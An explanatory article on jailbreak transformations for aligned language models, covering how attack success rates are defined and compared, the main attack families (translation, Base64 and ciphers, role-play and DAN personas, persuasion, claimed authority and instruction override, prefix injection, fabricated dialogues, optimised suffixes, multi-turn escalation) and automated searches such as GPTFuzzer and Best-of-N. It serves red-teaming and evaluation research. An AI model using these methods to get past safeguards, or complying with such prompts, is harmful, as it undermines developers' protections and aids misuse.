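# Jailbreak transformations for aligned language models: the main families, handcrafted and automated methods, and how to compare their success rates across models

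## What a jailbreak mutator is and what a success rate counts

A jailbreak mutator is a rule or program that rewrites a harmful request so that a language model that refused the original might answer the new version. It may translate the request, scramble its spelling, or wrap it in a story. Researchers use mutators to test how well models resist such attacks, and they usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked. The same percentage can mean different things in two papers, because the definition of success and the number of attempts allowed vary.

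### Aligned models and jailbreaks

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. This stage of training does not teach the model to refuse dangerous questions, so developers train it further. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers and the training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. "Alignment" can refer to any effort to bring AI systems into line with human values, but Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, use it as jailbreak researchers do, to mean making sure that a model does not generate harmful content. An aligned model in this sense usually declines a plainly stated harmful request. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, treat a full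 refusal, sometimes with a reason or a safer suggestion, as the behaviour the model's developers want.

This refusal is a learned tendency, and it can fail on wording that the safety training did not cover. GPT-4, for instance, proved vulnerable to requests in languages with little written material online, a kind of attack absent from its safety training, as Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, recount. A jailbreak is a prompt that exploits such a gap. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task compactly. Given a target model LLM, a harmful goal $G$ and a function JUDGE that decides whether a response fulfils the goal,

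$$\text{find a prompt } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\,G)=\text{True}.$$

The prompt $P$ can be any string of tokens. After enough rewriting, it may look harmless or like gibberish, so the goal $G$ is given separately so that the judge can compare the response with what the attacker originally wanted.

A jailbreak prompt often has to get past other defences as well as the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates model-level defences, which change the model itself, from system-level defences, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Commercial products commonly combine the two, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which covers the International AI Safety Report. When a product blocks a prompt, the tester may not know which layer blocked it, and a comparison between an unfiltered downloaded model and a filtered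 commercial service partly measures the effect of the filters.

None of these layers has yet kept determined attackers out. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports successful jailbreaks of every system tested, though for some models the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Those are universal jailbreaks, which get a model to help with a whole harmful process over many exchanges. An ASR measures only how often a given attack works on a given list of requests, and a model can improve a lot on one measure while barely changing on the other.

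### The mutator as a random map

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, give the formal definition. A mutator $M$ takes a request $p$ and some settings $\theta$, and returns a probability distribution over possible new prompts. Applying the mutator means drawing one prompt from that distribution:

$$p' \sim M(p;\theta).$$

The randomness comes from how Bugnot and colleagues build their mutators. Each mutator is a call to a language model with handwritten instructions for one kind of rewriting. A language model normally picks each next token at random from the likely candidates, favoring the more probable ones, so two calls to paraphrase the same sentence will probably produce different paraphrases. The settings $\theta$ cover the instructions, the choice of rewriting model, the sampling controls (such as temperature, which sets how readily the model picks less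 likely tokens) and the random seed. They expect repeated calls under fixed settings to give independent samples, but this can hold only if the seed changes from call to call, even though it is part of $\theta$.

Some mutators are deterministic. A fixed encoding such as Base64, a standard way of writing data in letters, digits and a few symbols, always turns a given request into the same string. It fits the definition as a distribution with all its probability on that string.

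Random transformations need more care to measure than deterministic ones. If the tester samples only one rewrite per request and the attack fails, the transformation may be ineffective against that model, or another rewrite might have worked. A second run over the same requests can therefore give a different success rate, even when the target model's replies are deterministic.

People were writing jailbreaks by hand before jailbreak research adopted the word "mutator". Among the earliest and best known are the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which press the model to ignore its restrictions. Bugnot and colleagues credit the original to a Reddit user, walkerspider. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as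 jailbreaks. The word "mutator" comes from fuzzing, a software testing method from around 1990 in which a tool feeds a program many odd inputs and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers alter sample inputs, called seeds, and *Custom Mutators*, part of the documentation for the fuzzer AFL++, uses "mutator" for a component that makes the changes. Yu and colleagues took the idea from AFL, the fuzzer on which AFL++ builds. Random changes to raw data tend to turn English into nonsense, so their GPTFuzzer has a language model apply five "mutate operators" (generate, crossover, expand, shorten and rephrase), in a loop that keeps the variants that succeed.

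The meaning of "mutator" has shifted slightly since the word was borrowed. GPTFuzzer mutates a template (reusable text with a blank for the harmful request) and leaves the request unchanged, whereas the mutators of Bugnot and colleagues rewrite the request itself. "Seed" likewise refers to the template in GPTFuzzer and to the request in Bugnot and colleagues' paper.

### From request to rate

Every measurement of a jailbreak's success rate follows the same steps, which *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes. The tester takes a harmful request from a fixed list, and a transformation turns it into a new prompt. The target model, which is the model under test, responds to the new prompt. A judge then classifies the response as a success or failure for the attack. The judge may be a person, a word-matching rule, a trained classifier or another language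 model. Finally, the tester adds up the verdicts.

Papers have not settled on names for these parts:

| Part of the chain | Other names for it |
|---|---|
| Harmful request | forbidden prompt (Souly and colleagues); question (Yu and colleagues); behaviour (Mazeika and colleagues) |
| New prompt | jailbroken prompt (Souly and colleagues); jailbreak prompt (Yu and colleagues); test case (Mazeika and colleagues) |
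| Target model | victim model (Souly and colleagues); target LLM (Bugnot and colleagues) |
| Judge | evaluator (Souly and colleagues); judgment model (Yu and colleagues); classifier (Mazeika and colleagues) |

In the simplest design each request gets one rewrite and one response. Write $P_1,\dots,P_n$ for the requests, $R_i$ for the response to the rewritten version of $P_i$, and let the judge $J$ return 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

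$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(R_i;P_i).$$

With 50 requests and 13 successes, the ASR is 13/50, or 26%. This is a one-shot ASR, since each request was tried only once. If the 50 requests are a random sample of some wider class of harmful requests, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 40%, so the estimate is fairly rough.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) can mislead. It suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed, but the rate normally measures the fraction of goals achieved, where a goal is a harmful request and is achieved if the attacker gets what they wanted. The two fractions are equal when each request gets one try. They can differ when each request gets several. If the tester makes four tries at each of the 50 requests, and 20 of the 200 tries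 succeed, spread over 13 requests, then 10% of the tries worked, but a best-of-four rule, which counts a request as a success if any of its four tries works, gives 26%. Mazeika and colleagues define ASR for a single harmful behaviour as the share of test cases that elicit it. Averaged over behaviours, their figure matches the formula above when each behaviour has one test case, but can differ when there are several.

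Judges also differ in what they count as a success. Bugnot and colleagues count a response only if it is unsafe and satisfies the intent of the original request, so an offensive but irrelevant reply scores zero. Souly and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score between 0 and 1 for how specific and convincing the answer is. An average of these scores can be mistaken for a percentage of successes.

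The target model's configuration can also change the ASR. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before the user's text), the temperature and the maximum reply length. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens generated could change the ASR by up to 30% under the string-matching judges of earlier work. They fixed the number at 512 and concluded that comparisons across papers with different limits had been close to meaningless.

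### What the attacker can see, and where the attack was built

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would shift the output. With black-box access, an attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Purpura and colleagues call these open-box and closed-box. Some services also reveal the probability the model assigned to each token, and the JailbreakBench leaderboard labels attacks that rely on those probabilities separately. The US standards agency's official terminology, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A mutator that paraphrases or translates needs only black-box access, so it can run against any model that accepts text, while a gradient-based attack has to start from a model whose weights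 are available.

A single-turn attack puts everything into one prompt, while a multi-turn attack works through a dialogue, for example by starting with innocent questions and gradually escalating. Purpura and colleagues also use "multi-turn" for methods that revise a prompt until one version works. These methods keep track of earlier attempts but do not depend on a conversation with the target. This distinction affects how attempts are counted in a success rate, since a long conversation may count as one attempt while ten separate prompts count as ten.

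Finally, an attack can be direct, meaning the attacker constructs the transformation using the target model, or a transfer attack, meaning the attacker constructs it using a different model and then tries it on the target. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested transfer attacks by optimising strings of tokens on openly available models, chiefly Vicuna, and sending them to closed commercial ones. The strings succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Claude. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable partly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the gap between 84% and 2.1% reflects how closely each target resembled the source model as well as how robust it was. Chao and colleagues similarly note that, when testing a defence, attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on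 what an attacker could achieve by tailoring the attack to that defence.

### The common lists of requests

Most papers draw their harmful requests from a few public sets:

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, supplies 520 short harmful instructions in the version that later papers use.
- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text and 110 pair a request with an image.
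- JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues, has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, each with a benign counterpart on the same topic to catch models that refuse too much.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, has 313 requests in six categories, chosen so that a judge can check the answers against known facts.

These sets overlap. In JailbreakBench, 18% of the behaviours come from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. About a tenth of StrongREJECT also comes from AdvBench. Results from two of these sets are therefore somewhat less independent than they seem.

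### What to check before comparing two rates

Nobody would compare two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another and call the first drug better. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to argue that many ASR comparisons make the same mistake. An observed rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, the estimand, such as the probability that one attempt succeeds on a request of a certain kind. Comparing two rates makes sense only if their estimands are comparable and each test measures its own estimand accurately. In practice that comes down to questions about how each test was set up:

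- Did both tests use the same requests, and would answering them really breach the rules that the model is supposed to follow?
- How often does each model answer those requests with no transformation at all?
- Who or what produced the transformations, with what access, and on which model?
- Did the prompts go to a bare model or to a product with filters, and under what system prompt, temperature and length limit?
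- How many rewrites and responses did each request get, and what rule turned them into one verdict?
- What did the judge count as success, and does it make the same kinds of error on both models' responses?

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often defined ASR ambiguously and that the released code often omitted the calculation. They also warn that researchers usually can't repair a mismatch afterwards unless the original testers logged their data in fine detail, which is a good reason to save every rewrite, response and verdict from the first run.

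## Sorting transformations into families

A family is a group of transformations that work by the same mechanism. Base64 and a letter-substitution cipher produce prompts that look nothing alike, but they belong to one family because each hides a request that the model has to decode. Testers sort transformations this way to see which mechanisms their results cover. If a model resists forty role-play prompts, the tester has covered only one family and still knows little about how the model would handle the same requests in Zulu.

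These families don't depend on the topic of the request. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) was early to classify technique and intended harm separately, since a technique can serve many harms, and the same harm can be pursued with different techniques. It sorted techniques by the level of language they exploit, from spelling and vocabulary up to grammar, meaning and context. The later schemes compared below sort by what the prompt does to the model or how the attacker obtained the prompt.

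### Two proposed causes

Many explanations of why jailbreaks work go back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

They called one of them competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt in which the first two favour an answer and only the safety training favours a refusal. Prefix injection, for example, tells the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, but once the model has written the phrase, a refusal becomes unlikely because text that begins by agreeing seldom goes on to refuse.

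The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may have learned to read a format, such as Base64, that its safety training never included. The model can then answer a harmful request written in that format, because its refusal behaviour does not carry over to it.

Wei and colleagues designed attacks based on both ideas and tested them on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The new attacks succeeded on every request in a collection drawn from the models' own red-teaming sets. This is good evidence that the ideas help people find jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they explain why jailbreaks work, because an attacker who tries many methods may succeed for some reason other than the one that suggested the method.

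The two causes predict different results. If mismatch is the cause, the attack should work only on models that can read the disguised request, and adding disguised requests to the safety training should help prevent it. If competition is the cause, a familiar, readable prompt can still work, and extra training examples will help only if they change which aim the model follows.

### Changing the words, the language or the characters

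Rewording changes the vocabulary or grammar of a request but keeps its language and, ideally, its meaning. For example, it might swap a sensitive word for a euphemism or move the sentence into the past tense. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a taxonomy for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, describes rewording as an attack on refusal rules and shallow classifiers that depend on particular words. This is a mild form of mismatched generalisation, in which the model learned to refuse one phrasing but not similar ones. However, a question about how people once did something differs slightly from a question about how to do it now, and a model may answer the reworded version because it is less harmful.

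Translation changes the language of a request and leaves it otherwise plain. It is probably the simplest case of mismatched generalisation, since safety training covers some languages much better than others. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also known as JailbreakRadar, uses Zulu as an example of a poorly covered language. The choice of language therefore matters as much as the decision to translate. The translation mutator of Bugnot and colleagues picks a language at random, so its success rate is an average over well-covered and barely covered languages, and it could be low even if the model seldom refuses in a few of them.

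Encoding and character changes alter how a request looks but leave its meaning recoverable. Light versions use misspellings, odd spacing, inserted symbols or lookalike letters, which break up the words a filter searches for and change how the text divides into tokens. Heavier versions put the whole text into Base64 or a cipher, or cut it into fragments that the model has to reassemble, and may leave no sensitive words for a filter to find. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, present a taxonomy called PIAtlas for prompt injection, a related attack in which an attacker's text overrides an application's instructions. They attribute the weakness to a gap between what defences inspect and what the model can read. Detectors often classify only plain English, and adversarial training includes few encoded examples.

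Base64 cannot jailbreak a model that cannot decode it, so a low success rate in this family may reflect either good safety training or poor decoding. A tester can tell the two apart by encoding some harmless questions and checking whether the model answers them properly.

### Changing the situation, the reasons or the speaker's standing

A fictional or role-based frame leaves the request largely intact but places it in a context such as a story whose character needs the information, a persona without restrictions or a simulated world with other rules. The "Do Anything Now" prompts are an example. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a model's safety behaviour depends partly on the scenario used in its later training, in which an assistant talks to a user. A frame uses the model's skill at role-play to replace that scenario.

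Both causes may partly explain why this family works. Developers train models to write fiction and stay in character, and a fictional frame can bring that aim into conflict with safety training. An elaborate story within a story may also be unlike anything in the safety training. But persona prompts are in ordinary English and have been well known for years, so developers have presumably trained against many of them. For those that still work, competing objectives seem the better explanation.

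Persuasion gives the model a reason to comply. The user may argue that refusing would do more harm than answering, appeal to urgency or sympathy, or assert something untrue about the world. Bugnot and colleagues use separate mutators for false information ("model gaslighting") and fallacious argument ("cognitive hacking"). Damianakis and Psounis think persuasion works because models learn from human writing to be susceptible to social pressure, and because developers train them to be helpful. They classify a prompt as persuasion if it gives a real-world purpose and as framing if it is set in an imaginary world. A user who claims to need the information for a novel is therefore persuading, while one who starts telling the story is framing, though many prompts do both.

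Claimed authority and instruction override change who appears to be speaking or which instructions seem to apply. The prompt might claim special privileges for the user or tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions. *Guarding the Guardrails*, which sorts jailbreaks into seven families, treats privilege escalation as separate from both persuasion and impersonation. Developers rank the sources of text that a model reads. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compile from several companies' documents, safety rules come first, then the system prompt, then the user, and web pages and other retrieved text have no authority. But models receive all of this as text in one context and separate instructions from other text only weakly, so an attacker can claim a higher rank in prose or format the text to resemble a message from a higher-ranking source.

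Neither of the causes given in *Jailbroken* explains especially well why false claims work. When a model accepts a false claim of authority, its objectives need not conflict, and the wording may be familiar. The model has applied a reasonable rule to the wrong facts. More refusal training would help only by making the model less likely to accept such claims in general, including honest ones. Checking authority outside the prompt, one of the countermeasures that Damianakis and Psounis list, addresses the problem more directly.

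Overrides also raise the question of how jailbreaks relate to prompt injections. Maple and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a special case of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis instead define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training and a prompt injection as an attack that overrides an application's or user's trusted instructions. Under their definitions, an attack can be either one without being the other. Anyone borrowing prompts from an injection dataset needs to check each prompt's goal, because many aim to make a support bot recommend a competitor or reveal its system prompt. A model that complies with these has broken the application's rules without producing the kind of harmful content that a jailbreak test counts.

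### Changing the format, the examples or the conversation

Structured formats keep the content of a request but restate it as code, a database query, an equation or a form. *JailBound* (2026) attributes the success of these prompts to models often having weaker safeguards in programming contexts, as mismatched generalisation would predict. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests an explanation closer to competing objectives. Developers optimise commercial assistants to handle code and specifications reliably, which may make them more vulnerable to these prompts. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would require an experiment that varied the safety training.

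Some prompts in this group constrain the answer more than the question. They demand a particular opening, as prefix injection does, supply a template with no room for a refusal, or leave a sentence half-written for the model to finish. Much like Wei and colleagues, Damianakis and Psounis say these prompts work because a model tends to continue a response once it has passed the point at which it would refuse.

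Another method leaves the request unchanged but places before it invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Language models pick up patterns from examples in a prompt and continue them without further training, so these exchanges make the model less likely to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis classify such prompts as fabricated conversation, along with fake system messages, because the prompts attribute to the assistant things it never wrote.

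Optimised strings also leave the request word for word. The attacker appends a sequence of tokens, often gibberish, that an algorithm has found to make compliance more likely. The best-known examples are the strings that Zou and colleagues transferred from open models to commercial ones. This family combines the two causes, because the algorithm searches for a string that forces an affirmative opening, as prefix injection does, and the string it finds is unlike anything in the safety training. Such unusual strings are also easier to detect, because a filter can measure perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model, and block prompts that score too high.

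In multi-turn escalation, each question builds on the model's earlier answers. The attack changes the conversation before the final request, which may only ask the model to continue, so a filter that checks one message at a time has little to detect. Damianakis and Psounis classify gradual escalation as commitment, the persuasion tactic of winning small agreements first, and record the number of turns separately. Competing objectives explain part of the effect, since a refusal late in the conversation would be inconsistent with what the model has already written. Safety training may also include fewer long conversations than single questions, in which case mismatch would contribute too.

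Mismatched generalisation best explains translation and encoding, while competing objectives best explain required openings, worked examples and persona prompts. Most of the other families could involve either, and false claims need a different explanation. The distinction matters most when repairing a model, because decoding the input before checking it may stop Base64 attacks but will not stop a persona prompt written in plain English.

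### Four published schemes

No two of the main published schemes divide this territory in the same way. Bugnot and colleagues put twelve mutators into four categories:

- Evasion and elicitation disguises the request. It includes translation, obfuscation, paraphrasing, fictional scenarios and encryption.
- Manipulation of model behaviour tries to confuse or trick the model. It includes role-play, privilege escalation, gaslighting and cognitive hacking.
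- Contextual exploitation interferes with how the model handles its context, and includes prompt injection.
- Multi-shot prompting has one mutator, which supplies worked examples.

The twelfth mutator, forced text completion, gives the model a sentence to finish. All twelve describe what happens to the prompt, but the categories overlap. A story that gives the model a character to play both disguises the request and manipulates the model's behaviour. The description of multi-shot prompting includes guiding the model through multiple interactions, but the category's only mutator puts the examples in one prompt.

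Chu and colleagues sort 17 attacks into six categories by whether the attacker altered the original question and, if so, how the attacker produced the new prompt. Human-based attacks use prompts that people shared online. Obfuscation-based attacks encode, translate or fragment the question. Heuristic-based attacks improve a starting prompt by mutation, random search or a genetic algorithm, and feedback-based attacks revise prompts using gradients or scores. Fine-tuning-based attacks train a separate model to write the prompts. Parameter-based attacks leave the question unchanged and change how the target model samples its answer.

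Five of these categories describe how the attack was created, while obfuscation describes what the prompt looks like. The heuristic and feedback categories also overlap somewhat, since a genetic algorithm needs a score to decide which candidates to keep.

Fang and colleagues avoid the mixture by giving each attack two labels, carrier and search. The carrier is the packaging around the harmful intent, and it can be linguistic reframing, a contextual wrapper, a formal wrapper such as code, obfuscation that the model must undo, or a pool of several strategies. The search is how the attacker finds the prompt. The attacker may construct it in a single pass, sample several random versions, adapt it using a stored history without querying the target, or refine it in a loop using the target's responses. Fang and colleagues mark multi-turn attacks with an asterisk instead of giving them a separate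 category.

The MLCommons scheme is the strictest. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) arranges attacks in a tree with four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, called leaves. Perturbation changes the surface of the text but keeps its meaning. Encoding Abuse hides or repackages the request through encodings, invisible characters or structured containers. Overt Carriers use open methods such as override commands and role-play. Composition and Ordering depends on how the parts of a prompt fit together. Each attack is assigned to exactly one leaf according to its dominant mechanism, and the scheme does not cover multi-turn attacks.

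Maple and colleagues drafted the tree from existing knowledge, then sorted published attacks into it, revising definitions and branches until every attack in their collection had one place. They set six requirements for such a scheme: it should cover only single prompts, sort by mechanism first, give each attack one leaf, split each branch by one rule, define its categories through runnable examples, and span the major families. By their own scoring, their tree meets all six, and none of the earlier frameworks they compared does.

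### Three transformations in four schemes

The schemes differ in how they classify translation, fictional framing and genetic search. A genetic search keeps a population of prompts and repeatedly recombines and mutates the better ones. AutoDAN, one of the attacks Chu and colleagues tested, runs such a search starting from handwritten jailbreak prompts.

| Scheme | Translation | Fictional frame | Genetic search |
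|---|---|---|---|
| Bugnot and colleagues | Evasion and elicitation | Evasion and elicitation for a story; manipulation of model behaviour for a role | No place, because the study excludes adaptive search |
| Chu and colleagues | Obfuscation-based | Depends on who or what wrote it | Heuristic-based |
| Fang and colleagues | Single pass; no carrier names translation | Contextual wrapper, with any of the four search labels | Refinement in a loop if it queries the target; the carrier depends on the resulting prompt |
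| Maple and colleagues | Outside the stated scope | Overt Carriers for role-play; Composition and Ordering for a scenario built around the request | Depends on the kind of prompt it produces |

Only two schemes clearly assign translation to a family, though it should be easy to classify. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, reframing covers paraphrase and changes of tense, person or voice, and obfuscation covers text that the model has to decode, so a request in Zulu does not clearly belong to either. In the MLCommons taxonomy, Maple and colleagues exclude multilingual attacks from scope, but their sixth requirement includes translation among the dominant classes that a scheme should cover. Their claim to meet all six requirements needs a qualification on this point.

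The fictional frame shows the difference between sorting by effect and sorting by origin. Suppose three prompts contain much the same story, but a person posted the first online, a language model wrote the second while revising its attempts against a target, and a genetic algorithm evolved the third. Chu and colleagues would call them human-based, feedback-based and heuristic-based, respectively. Fang and colleagues would give all three the same carrier and record the difference in the search label. Chu and colleagues' six categories therefore separate results that someone would need to combine to judge whether a model can withstand fiction.

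Sorting by origin is useful for other questions, such as why some attacks are easy to block. Chu and colleagues found that heuristic attacks often performed well, but that even lightweight defences stopped them completely. They attribute this weakness to the handwritten seeds from which the attacks start, which leave similar patterns in the resulting prompts. A scheme based only on mechanism could miss that connection. Knowing the origin also gives a tester some idea of how much work the attacker had to do, which helps in judging how likely an attack is.

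Even the MLCommons taxonomy partly classifies prompts by origin. Maple and colleagues write that a prompt's branch depends only on its observable properties, but within Perturbation they separate edits that a person makes to one prompt from rewrites that an automated process or a long probing campaign produces for reuse. Two identical paraphrases could then be placed in different leaves because they were produced differently. Searches raise the same difficulty, since a search may yield a reusable trigger, which belongs under Perturbation, or a new arrangement of parts, which belongs under Composition and Ordering.

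Some other surveys mix the two questions more freely. *SoK* (2026), on robustness against jailbreak attacks, sorts attacks into seven types, including those that exploit exposed signals such as token probabilities, those that use another language model to write prompts, and those that take several rounds. One attack could easily fit all three types, in which case the survey classifies it by its dominant mechanism.

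Attack names are unreliable as well. In the study by Chu and colleagues, AIM is a handwritten prompt from a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, AIM stands for Alphabet Index Mapping, an obfuscation attack from 2025. Merging the two sets of results by attack name would combine unrelated methods.

### What the sorting is for

When MLCommons (2026) announced its taxonomy, it complained that organisations test with informal collections of attacks and so cannot easily justify their claims about coverage. Well-known styles tend to dominate these collections. Maple and colleagues say that the collections usually favour role-play templates and persona prompts and underrepresent less visible methods. If next year's test contains fewer role-play prompts, a model may seem to have improved when only the mix of attacks has changed.

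A taxonomy lets readers count the mechanisms a benchmark leaves untested, which a list of attack names alone does not. The MLCommons benchmark implemented twelve attacks, with at least one in each of its eight categories. Each attack falls under one mechanism, so at least five of the seventeen mechanisms went untested.

Sorting also allows separate reporting for each family, which matters because the ranking of families changes from model to model. These comparisons depend on which attacks are sampled, however. Of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, six refine their prompts in a loop with the target. Five of those use contextual wrappers and the sixth uses a pool of strategies, so none has a purely formal or obfuscated carrier. An average for this search method therefore mostly reflects contextual wrappers. Labeling attacks by both carrier and search method shows the overlap, but only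 a more balanced set of attacks could remove it.

Defenders can use the families to choose a remedy, which they can't do from a single overall success rate. Damianakis and Psounis pair each of their six classes with the defences that target it. For obfuscation, they list decoding the text before checking it and filtering by perplexity. They suggest training the model to respond consistently whatever the frame for fictional frames, and using classifiers that inspect the output for demands on the form of the answer.

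Two attacks can share a mechanism but differ greatly in how well they are built, so attacks in the same category aren't always interchangeable. When a transformation produces an invalid prompt, the MLCommons benchmark replaces it with a prompt from a different attack in the same category. This preserves coverage, but it preserves the difficulty of the test only if attacks in one category are about equally strong.

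### Mixed attacks and the one-label rule

Maple and colleagues argue for giving each attack a single label because it aids reproducibility. If a prompt can belong to several categories, annotators may disagree about it, it inflates several coverage counts, and success rates for each category become harder to compare between releases. Their scheme avoids these problems by leaving out prompts that combine techniques when none is clearly dominant, which they reserve for future versions.

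The available evidence suggests that assigning each attack a single mechanism omits or simplifies a lot. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 prompt-injection templates from thirteen benchmarks, giving each template every label that applied. Only 38.3% of the templates belonged to a single class, and the median template used two classes and three techniques. Obfuscation appeared without any other class in 4 of 252 cases. These figures may not carry over from prompt injections to jailbreaks. They also somewhat overstate the mixing of tricks, because the three most common pairs of classes all include instruction manipulation, which is broad enough to cover a plain command. Even so, a scheme that expects most attacks to have one mechanism would fit this collection poorly.

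Assigning an attack to one family can obscure why it works. One attack in *Jailbroken* combines Base64 with a required opening and style for the response, so it exploits both of the causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. Chu and colleagues classify it as obfuscation. If it succeeds where plain Base64 fails, that success counts toward the obfuscation category, and a reader may wrongly attribute it to the encoding alone.

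The effect on a reported rate can be large. In an invented example, a tester labels 100 prompts as encoding, and 30 of them also contain a role-play frame. If 60% of the framed prompts succeed and 10% of the prompts that use encoding alone do, the category has 25 successes out of 100. A developer might respond by improving the decoding filter, even though 18 of the 25 successes involved a frame. The tester would still need to try role-play without encoding to learn whether the frame or the combination was responsible.

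One solution is to give mixed attacks their own category. *JailBound* has one for compositional and hybrid attacks, and Fang and colleagues reserve a carrier for attacks that select or combine strategies by design. This keeps mixed attacks in the count, but it groups attacks that have little in common, such as a translated role-play and an encoded form.

Damianakis and Psounis instead label pieces of text and let one attack carry several labels. Their results weaken the claim that multiple labels must be unreliable. A language model assigned the labels, and on 300 sampled records it agreed closely with the first author, with a micro-F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques, where 1 means complete agreement. The first author was the only person in the comparison and had helped design the taxonomy, so outside annotators might agree less.

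It seems sensible for a new test to record every mechanism in a prompt, with separate fields for the search method and the number of turns, and to add a primary label if a benchmark requires one. The success rates for different mechanisms will then overlap, so adding them up would count some prompts more than once. But a later analyst can reduce several labels to one. If only one label was recorded, the analyst would need the prompts to recover the others, and benchmarks such as MLCommons keep their prompts private.

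## How transformations are written by hand or found by search

Papers usually call a jailbreak either handcrafted or automated, but the label combines three questions: who devised the transformation, who or what applies it to each request, and who or what selects among the results. A reader could reasonably use either label for the mutators of Bugnot and colleagues, because people devised them by writing an instruction for each, but a language model applies them. There is no selection step, so every rewrite goes to the target model.

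The terms "handcrafted" and "automated" are more useful if both can apply to the same method. A handcrafted transformation is one that a person devised, even if a program later applies it. An automated search uses an algorithm to generate or select prompts. GPTFuzzer is both, because it starts from templates that people wrote and searches for better versions of them.

Handcrafted jailbreaks can also be the product of selection, which is easy to overlook. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared their automated attack, PAIR, with the ten most successful templates from a website where people shared jailbreaks. They acknowledge that this choice introduces strong selection bias. Many users had in effect already run a search, and the query count doesn't include their failed attempts.

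### Templates and written instructions

With a fixed template, a short script only has to insert each request, with no feedback or iteration, so nearly all the work happens beforehand. When Yu and colleagues gathered seed templates for GPTFuzzer, they dropped those that needed manual editing for each new question and converted multi-turn ones to a single turn, which left 77 templates.

They then tried all 77 on 100 questions and reported the success rate of the best one. This is already a search, and it takes 77 queries per question. The reported rate will also tend to be a little too high, because the same questions were used to choose the best one and to measure it.

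Bugnot and colleagues replace the script with a language model, again without feedback. They excluded adaptive search so that its effects would not obscure how two mutators interact. A model varies the wording more than a template can, but it may also change the meaning of the request or, if it has had safety training, refuse to write the prompt.

Rewording a jailbreak template may not make it much more effective. Yu and colleagues tested a method called Masterkey by having ChatGPT rewrite the best human template five times, and the rewrites did about as well as the human templates. They attribute this to the method using neither feedback from the attack nor varied mutators.

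### Random changes

Best-of-N jailbreaking makes copies of a request with random changes, such as shuffled text or altered capitals. It sends each copy to the target model and stops when a judge finds a harmful reply or after N attempts. Failed attempts don't affect how it makes later copies. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes that the method also needs no information about the model's internals.

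The prompts that Best-of-N finds are often unreliable. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports a test that resent each successful prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, the text prompts drew a harmful reply only about 30% of the time on average. At temperature 0, a prompt tended to either work consistently or fail consistently. The paper concludes that the method succeeds more by exploiting randomness in the system than by discovering reliable patterns. A tester who reruns a saved prompt should therefore expect it to fail often, even if the model hasn't changed.

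Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, removed most of the luck in sampling by having each target always pick its most probable next token. They tried 25 random alterations of each request, without feedback or a helper model. Success rates rose by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points on aligned models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. The gain must have come from the alterations, because an unaltered prompt would have received the same reply every time. Small changes scattered through the request worked much better than a random string inserted in one place.

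### Fuzzing

GPTFuzzer keeps a pool of templates. In each round it selects one, has ChatGPT mutate it, inserts the harmful question and queries the target. If a trained classifier judges that the attack worked, GPTFuzzer adds the new template to the pool, and otherwise discards it. For a single question, the search stops at the first success or after 500 queries. Yu and colleagues also ran it on 100 questions at once, with a total budget of 50,000 queries, and kept any template that worked on at least one question.

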